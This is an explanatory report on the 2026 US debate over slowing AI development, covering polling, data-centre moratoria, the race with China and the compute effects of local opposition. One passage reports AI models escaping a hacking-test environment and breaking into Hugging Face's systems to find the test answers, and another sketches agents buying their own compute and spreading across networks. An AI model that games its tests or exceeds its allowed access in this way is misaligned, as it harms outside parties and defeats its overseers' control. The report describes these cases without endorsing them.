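# Public Alarm About AI, an American Slowdown and the Race with China: Effects and Safety Trade-offs

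## The dispute over slowing American AI

The dispute is over whether the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly than it could, and how a slower pace would affect AI safety and the country's lead over China. Many Americans think AI is moving too fast. Voters, legislators and some employees of AI companies have begun to act on that view by opposing data centres, proposing laws and asking for ways to slow the whole industry. Critics of a slowdown reply that China would not slow down too, and that a closer race would tempt developers in both countries to skip safety work. Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 the dispute reached the White House and an election campaign.

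### Basic concepts

Developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line. They run it on very large amounts of text and other data, then on practice tasks, and adjust the billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many recent models can work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the agent takes a long series of steps towards it, such as writing and running programs and searching the web.

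Training and running a model takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A model's quality depends mainly on how much compute was used to train it, as the blogger Scott Alexander explained in late 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A county's vote on a data centre can therefore affect America's race with China.

Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend. It is difficult because training rewards whatever the developers can score, and a model may learn to earn the score in a way they did not want. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that such a fault may also stay hidden until the model has more autonomy or ability.

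Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes one version, sketched by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Researchers worry more about loss of control as AI takes over designing and training its successors, a process they call recursive self-improvement. Each generation might then arrive before people could check the last one.

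### How the dispute came to a head in 2026

In January David Sacks, President Donald Trump's "AI czar" at the time, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he feared a "fit of pessimism" in the West. According to Fortune (2026), he thought America could lose the AI race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, and he objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres.

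Events in July gave both sides evidence. OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan reports that they were looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic announced at about the same time that its own models had broken out, and both companies paused some of their evaluations, according to PBS. The damage was small, but people in the industry were alarmed that capable agents had attacked a target nobody had given them, in pursuit of a score, which is the failure that alignment researchers had long described.

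Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also came out in July and beat the best American systems on several tests. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with measures such as data-centre bans. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web.

On 28 July, staff of the frontier developers published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means raising AI capabilities more slowly than possible, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. The petition opened with 1,171 names and soon had 1,324, according to the software blogger Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,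 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they agreed with their critics that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all would do better if all cooperated.

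The argument reached a much larger public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 150 million views. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, not that it is a sham. Coxon resigned two months before any of the researcher's Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so sceptics' frequent explanation that such warnings are advertising for a powerful product fits this case badly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of the post, put the chance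 that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Within days the chief executives joined in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development, citing the Hugging Face incident and a sharp acceleration since the summer as AI took on more of the work of building AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call. Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", in a post quoted in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026).

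Trump answered on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland, that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails without naming any, blamed the warnings on "negative forces", and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. The next day he wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Vice President JD Vance said the administration was concerned about the risks, but he found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and said it felt like "a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

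Despite its slogans, the administration has restricted some AI models. Nolan notes that earlier in the summer Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These measures held up the release of finished models but left the companies free to develop stronger ones. Trump has not changed his position on development itself. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, as the Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. Earlier that month, American voters had approved 38 local measures to restrict data centres and elected governors opposed to such centres in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, according to El Cronista's *Billones en juego*.

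### The argument in four links

Sacks's warning at Davos contains an argument that others have since repeated. The headline of Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) compresses it into one line. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. **Alarm produces restrictions.** Public worry about AI leads to bans on data centres, to state and federal laws, and to pressure on companies to hold back.
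2. **Restrictions cost time.** With less compute, or with more tests to pass before each step, American developers reach a given level of capability later than they would have done.
3. **Lost time shrinks the lead.** The lead is the number of months by which the best American model was earlier in reaching the level that the best Chinese model has now. If American developers lose months and Chinese developers do not, it gets shorter.
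4. **A smaller lead changes how safely AI is built and who controls it.** Developers with a rival close behind may cut corners, that is, skip or shorten safety work in order to move faster. If the rival overtakes them, the Chinese government gains influence over the most powerful systems.

Every link in the argument is a matter of degree. A testing rule that delays a model by two weeks barely reduces a lead of many months, while a long national freeze on data centres might eliminate it. A person can therefore accept the whole chain in principle and still think the effect is too small to worry about.

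The chain also omits the purpose of slowing down, which is to give researchers time to make AI safer. A slowdown could shorten the lead and make developers somewhat more hurried. It could still leave the world safer if the extra months of alignment work were worth more than the caution lost, but they might not be.

### Who disputes which link

Sacks, Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reject any slowdown. They agree that restrictions driven by public alarm would shrink the American lead over China, and they want to prevent such restrictions. They worry about losing the lead chiefly because of who would then control AI. "We can't pause," Bessent said in September, because the Chinese would not, and if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further for military AI, judging the risk of moving too slowly greater than the risk of imperfect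 alignment. Alexander finds the camp inconsistent because some of its members, including Sacks, have also favoured selling advanced chips to China. He thinks such sales would shrink the American lead far more than any safety rule then under discussion.

Amodei and Altman would slow American AI only as far as the country's lead over China allows. Both think the lead matters, and Anthropic insists in a paper on the competition with China that democracies must stay ahead. But they dispute that slowing down has to mean losing the lead. Amodei holds that coordinated pacing could allow time for safety work while preserving it. Alexander makes a similar case, estimating that the safety rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. On that estimate, a country able to train a model ten times the size of its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times the size.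 The estimate covers modest requirements such as disclosure and testing. It does not apply to a data-centre ban or to the deliberate slowing that Altman and Amodei now propose, both of which would cost more.

Supporters of a moratorium or treaty want AI development to stop, at least temporarily, and most want it to stop everywhere. In July protesters marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. They demanded that the head of every major AI company commit publicly to pausing if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The campaign group PauseAI likewise asks for a treaty that China would have to sign. These campaigners reject the argument that lost time would shrink America's lead, because neither country gains on the other if both stop. It would be difficult, though, to get China to agree and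 then to check that it complies.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill that would freeze construction of large data centres in the United States alone. It is therefore open to the objection in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work* that a moratorium "does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." The objection would not apply to a treaty that bound both the United States and China.

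Others, such as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that there is a race to win. They argue that the contest has no finish line and that a lead doesn't last, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked when it released its first, o1, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its own. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Faster American progress may therefore speed up Chinese progress too. On this view, the corner-cutting in the last link comes from the belief in a race, which gives companies both a reason and an excuse to hurry, so a longer lead would not end it.

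Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) adds that the two countries have different goals. Private investment in ever larger models drives the American effort, while Chinese policy puts more weight on self-reliance in chips, lower costs and AI in physical machines. Some critics also distrust the race story because of who promoted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI urged Washington to take the Chinese threat seriously while they were winning large defence contracts. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but the threat could still be real.

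The example of o1 can also be used against Arbel and Tokson's argument. If Chinese developers need only a few months to follow an American advance, an American delay of a few months could let them draw level. The two professors acknowledge one possible route to a lasting lead, recursive self-improvement, in which the first country to have AI that improves itself would pull further ahead with each generation. They doubt this would happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would still limit progress. They wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. If that acceleration compounds, a short head start could grow instead of fading, which would make the lead more valuable and racing for it more dangerous.

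## How public alarm becomes political pressure

Alarm about AI is widespread in the United States, but it leads to restrictions unevenly. Americans have different fears about AI, few rank it among the country's main problems, and opponents can win much more easily in a county than in Congress.

### What Americans say

More Americans view AI negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found this in all five of the national surveys he compared, which drew respondents at random and excluded opt-in polls. One was a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In that survey, 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% said it made them more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The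 concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

The share of Americans who fear for human survival depends heavily on how the question is worded. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the often-quoted total of 73%. In October ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos instead asked 2,545 adults to rate the risk, and 33% called the risk of human extinction high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think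 AI could end humanity and don't care*. People can be concerned about something they consider improbable, so the 73% is better read as a measure of unease than as the share who expect extinction.

Answers to questions about speed depend just as much on wording. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the current pace of development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do. Politico asked whether to pause or continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The question in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* contrasted caution with rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

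| Poll | Date and respondents | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Published October 2026; US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 2026; US adults | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Politico (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults online | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
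| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | About 80% careful development, 20% rapid development |

Nearly half of Americans favoured a pause when the alternative was to carry on, but fewer than a third chose to stop when slowing down was also an option. Support for caution also differs by party. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

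Few of these questions made people weigh the possible downsides of a slowdown. In mid-September, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Both are possible only if China slows down too or the American lead is long enough to absorb the delay. Fox did ask people to choose, and they chose caution by four to one, but Fox did not tell them that caution might let China overtake the United States. The AP-NORC poll gives some idea of people's priorities. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only around half said the same about competing with China.

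### Jobs, power bills and catastrophe

In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. People with this fear want the government to protect workers. It could do so with retraining, benefits or limits on replacing staff with AI, none of which would have to slow the training of frontier models.

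Opposition to a nearby data centre has more to do with local effects. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, from March 2026, 65% opposed one in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that, when asked for reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. A survey of 1,000 adults in August also found 65% opposed, but it let people explain why in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 28% raised environmental harm, 15% the quality of life nearby and only 10% utility bills. The prompts in the Quinnipiac poll may explain much of the difference. A company can meet some of these objections by paying for its own power supply, or avoid them by building in another county.

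Fear of catastrophe leads more directly to demands on frontier developers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But when asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. Someone mainly worried about misuse may care more about who can use a powerful model than about how soon the next one is released.

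Local opposition has produced many of the restrictions so far, but safety is not its main motive. In the August survey, only 13% of respondents expressed distrust of AI or its industry when explaining their view of data centres. A county that rejects a data centre may therefore reduce American compute without making any model safer.

### Opinion in China

Chinese respondents are much more favourable to AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. This fits a wider pattern that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

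The Chinese figure probably overstates enthusiasm. Ipsos recruits its Chinese respondents online, and they are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested for such caution in a 2024 article in The China Quarterly. When they asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in a list experiment, in which respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones.

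Questions about AI are less dangerous for Chinese respondents to answer than questions about the party, and even if 20 to 40 percentage points of their enthusiasm for AI were insincere, China would still rank above the United States in the Ipsos survey. The difference in political systems matters more than the exact size of the gap. Worried Chinese citizens cannot elect a governor who promises a moratorium, so Chinese developers will face less public pressure even if the public becomes as anxious as Americans are. Beijing may restrict AI for its own reasons, but American public opinion can slow AI development in the United States without a matching slowdown in China.

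### From opinion to action

American opponents can exert pressure most easily through local government. A data centre usually needs zoning approval and permits, so a small group of residents can attend a hearing and press board members who live in the same town. They can argue that the building is a bad deal for the neighbourhood without having to persuade the country that AI is dangerous.

Governors respond to the same pressure when enough voters share the complaint. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, still won the governorship in November. She called the permit halt a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium. Opponents of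 data centres also won in Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

The November midterms also put data centres on some ballots. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 local measures, most of them bans, moratoria or tighter zoning, and reports that opponents of data centres won all but two. Other outlets' totals for successful measures range from 38 to 43. These votes are good evidence that opposition changes policy, because people voted on data centres rather than on a candidate's whole programme. But they took place where opponents were already strong enough to get a measure onto the ballot, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

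It is harder to tell whether AI decided any of the larger contests. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But voters sometimes take their views from a candidate they already like, which would produce the same correlation. Reason reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres did worse than Democrats who didn't, perhaps because many Republicans had turned against data centres too. Voters also had other reasons to punish the president's party. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to the rising cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses. AI probably contributed to the Democrats' victory, but they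 might have won without it.

Politicians' beliefs about the result could matter as much as its true causes. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. Hearings and subpoenas are the new Democratic majorities' quickest tools, because a congressional committee can use them without passing a law.

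Employees have a different kind of leverage because frontier developers depend on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. The July petition and Coxon's resignation showed that some staff share the public's fears. Their objections have also cost the industry political funding. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that supports light regulation, and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew the second donation after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes as massive pushback from OpenAI's employees.

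### Where the pressure is lost

Most Americans who worry about AI worry about other things more. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought it likely to end humanity but left it off that list. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3% named data centres as the most important issue facing the country. The exit poll figures look much larger because that poll asked voters to rate the importance of data centres without choosing between them and the economy. Voters who worry about data centres may also express this to politicians as worry about prices. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by lowering power bills, without restricting AI development.

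Industry money can also weaken the pressure, though it worked poorly in the most visible races. AI and crypto companies spent heavily through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by the super PAC Leading the Future won, but many of them held safe seats.

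Leading the Future's best-known success was a June primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law. Bores lost despite $15 million from Public First, a rival network whose funders include Anthropic's Amodei. His defeat mobilised supporters of regulation, and Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The contest was therefore partly between two groups of AI promoters, and money from a frontier developer's leadership now helps turn public alarm into pressure on Congress.

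A promised restriction may also do less than voters expect. After Abbott's announcement, the campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic system.

Public pressure to regulate AI weakens most in Washington. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But 41 senators can block most bills, and Trump can veto those that pass. Bills to regulate frontier models or freeze data-centre construction nationally face both obstacles.

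The administration is also trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to help, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year halt on such laws from a budget bill. Whether federal rules should override state laws remains a central dispute between the rival funding groups, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Zoning is harder for Washington to control, which is another reason alarm about AI so often leads to restrictions on buildings.

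### The claim that China drives the opposition

Some defenders of the data-centre boom argue that the opposition is partly a Chinese operation. Their main source is a two-part investigation by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. In June, House Republicans asked the FBI to investigate the matter (Collins 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). A letter from Senator Cotton's office also relies on the institute's findings.

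The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) does document some foreign activity. The first part of its report shows that Chinese state outlets such as CGTN and Global Times openly attacked American data centres. It also describes American non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, that have worked with Chinese state media and spent years publishing material against American AI. The second part, *China-Aligned 'Ground Game' Stalled or Blocked $23.6 Billion in American AI Infrastructure* (2026), tracks 21 local campaigns in 14 states involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist-Leninist party that shares some leaders with Singham's groups. These campaigns contributed to ten moratoria and one permanent ban.

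The claim that China directs the party's activism is mostly inferred from these contacts. The institute concedes that the public record does not show who pays for most of that activism. The party led some of the 21 campaigns but was only part of a coalition in others, so the $23.6 billion in the title is the total value of projects opposed by the party or by coalitions that included it. Nobody knows how much of that would have gone ahead otherwise. The first part also highlights more than $2 billion given to American advocacy groups by the charities of a Swiss billionaire and a British billionaire. Some recipients signed a letter calling for a national moratorium, but the total covers the charities' giving to advocacy in general, so it provides little evidence about funding for opposition to data centres and none of Chinese involvement.

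Others who looked for a large operation did not find one. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social media, followed the opposition for a year and saw no organised or large-scale foreign campaign, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts using AI-generated avatars. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) accepts that Chinese state media and fringe groups oppose data centres, and that such groups have helped to block a few. But Masley thinks the evidence of wider influence consists only of ineffective bot farms and organisations with very little reach.

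The party's role also appears limited based on the institute's own count. In May the institute counted at least 54 local moratoria, and the party had some involvement in ten of them, less than a fifth. Opinion has moved too widely for a small socialist party to be a likely cause. Voters were evenly split over a nearby data centre in a Heatmap poll in August 2025, and by May 2026 opponents outnumbered supporters by 71% to 21%. Even among Republicans, 52% were opposed in the August 2026 survey. Broad polling cannot rule out that an organised group tipped a close decision in one town, but the opposition would almost certainly exist without Chinese help. The institute's head of policy, Sam Lyman, acknowledges that Americans' worries about electricity and water are genuine.

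### Nuclear power and stem cells

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to separate the effect of public alarm from that of cost. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates and construction costs made new plants hard to finance. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the accident became the standard explanation for the end of America's nuclear expansion. Regulators responded by pausing new licences and requiring design changes, which delayed plants already under construction and added to their cost. Alarm therefore had its effect partly by raising costs that were already a problem, and utilities placed no new orders for about three decades.

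Restrictions took time to affect output. American nuclear generation more than doubled between 1979 and 1990, because companies finished many of the reactors they had already started. A backlash against data centres could likewise leave compute growing for several years before the lack of new projects slows it. The comparison is weaker on demand, which was faltering for nuclear power in the 1970s but is very strong for AI compute today.

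Other countries did pull ahead in building reactors, though not only because Americans were afraid. France committed to a large nuclear programme in 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident, to reduce its dependence on oil. China began building reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse in 2009, and the first entered commercial operation in 2018. The first American reactor of the same design, in Georgia, followed in 2023 after long delays and cost overruns.

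Moral objections led to the limits on stem-cell research, with no accident or cost problem that could also explain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared later American research with what they would have expected without the policy. Output was 35% to 40% below that level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely through leading American universities and collaborations with scientists abroad.

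Foreign researchers gained ground during those years, but one major breakthrough abroad is hard to credit to American restraint. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. The group repeated the result with human cells in 2007, and a group in Wisconsin published the same result at almost the same time.

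American stem-cell research needed other sources of money to recover, just as a company refused permission to build a data centre would need another site. Stem-cell researchers could also tolerate a delay of a couple of years, but frontier AI developers may not be able to, because their Chinese rivals are close behind.

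## Opposition to data centres and its effect on computing power

A developer that loses a site loses compute only if it cannot use the same chips elsewhere in time. By one rule of thumb, even a lasting loss of a fifth of American compute would set the country's AI developers back by only about one to two months. Opponents have stopped or delayed projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but developers might never have built many of them anyway. In October 2026 developers started construction on nearly twice as much capacity as in October 2025.

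### From a blocked site to missing compute

Besides local zoning approval, a large data centre needs environmental permits from state regulators, such as those for air pollution from on-site generators. The grid operator must also agree to connect the site, often after studying whether the network can carry the extra load. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW.

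A 100 MW data centre takes about 24 months to build in the United States, according to an opinion article republished by Freedom Bunker (2026). A refusal today therefore mostly reduces the compute available in about two years, and doesn't affect the data centres where developers are training their current models.

Developers buy chips separately from the building. If opposition blocks a site, they can install the chips in another data centre with spare power or store them, though stored chips lose value as newer ones come out. If chips are scarcer than buildings with power, blocking a site mostly moves the chips elsewhere. If the buildings are scarcer, compute is lost because some chips sit idle or developers order fewer.

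*Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late. A big reason was trouble getting electricity, which is currently scarce, and another was local resistance. Some of those projects would have been late even without opposition.

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Kern (2026) found in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power and a committed customer. Chevron, for example, is building a plant to supply Microsoft without using the grid. But most such plants burn gas, and the pollution has become another cause of protest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

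A developer can also move to another state, but must then find land and restart the permit and grid applications. Moving gets harder as restrictions spread. *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), a Roll Call article by two former senators, puts the number of communities with moratoria or bans at more than 300, in 44 states.

American companies that build abroad keep control of their compute but give a foreign government some power over it. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would help build a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. Europe is a less promising location. The article on Freedom Bunker puts construction time in Germany at 42 months and says Europe's own backlash against data centres has delayed or cancelled about $42 billion of investment.

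### Moratoria in New York, Texas and Congress

New York became the first state to pause large data centres on 14 July 2026, two months after Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres able to use 50 MW or more. The order does not cover local permits or data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Projects that already had all their permits can go ahead, according to Quartz (2026).

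New York's pause lasts for up to a year, but will end sooner if the state finishes its new environmental standards (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). About 30 applications were pending in the state (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). Data centres waiting for a grid connection in New York had a total demand of nearly 12 GW in May, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026).

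New York's legislature wants to go further, and in June it passed its own one-year moratorium, which would apply to data centres of 20 MW or more (Rockland County Business Journal, 2026). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). On 2 December, the bill's supporters were still urging her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

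Texas matters more for national compute because developers plan to build so much there. The state imposed two pauses, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that only one has publicly ended:

- **Grid approvals.** On 3 August Governor Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on. It also suspended its first group study of large new users. As of 28 November there was no public sign that it had lifted this pause.
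- **Environmental permits.** On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete. The agency went back to issuing them on 16 November, although ERCOT had only finished gathering information on the effects on communities.

A developer in Texas may therefore have permission to build a data centre but not to connect it. ERCOT is due to report on the audit by 10 December, and the state's utility regulators plan to discuss the findings on 17 December. The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. Governor-elect Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised to hold approvals until legislators pass new laws, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Developers who move quickly may get their permits before Hinojosa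 takes office.

Developers could not avoid the national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, by moving to another state. According to the article on Freedom Bunker, whose author opposes the bill, it would immediately freeze the construction of new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws, which would close off many sites abroad. Congress has not passed it.

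### How much opponents have stopped

Supporters of the data-centre boom often say that opponents blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026. The figure is the sum of two quarterly estimates by the research group Data Center Watch. The group's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. For April to June, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The half-year total already exceeds the $156 billion that the group's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives for all of 2025.

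Both 2026 estimates combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still open. The group's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted them separately. Over about two years up to early 2025, opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the proportions were the same in 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion would be blocked.

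Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. It found at least $260 billion in such cancellations from January to September, about half of it in the third quarter. That leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year, more than twice the $56 billion suggested by the older proportions. Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. However, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates $64 billion for the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure. Both counts indicate that opposition has grown quickly, but they differ too much to show how much investment it has stopped.

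Comparing these totals with the industry's annual spending is also misleading, because a project's value covers several years of spending and the companies' annual budgets include data centres in other countries. The $198 billion equals more than a quarter of the $745 billion that Tom's Hardware expects the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. That investment is not necessarily lost, since a delayed project still gets its money later and a company that cancels one site can spend the money on another.

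Many announced projects would never have opened, so blocking them does not reduce computing power. At the end of 2025 American developers had disclosed plans for 241 GW of data centres, but only a third of this was under active development, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie (2026). In Texas, large users had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Some developers had filed duplicate requests in different places. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first study.

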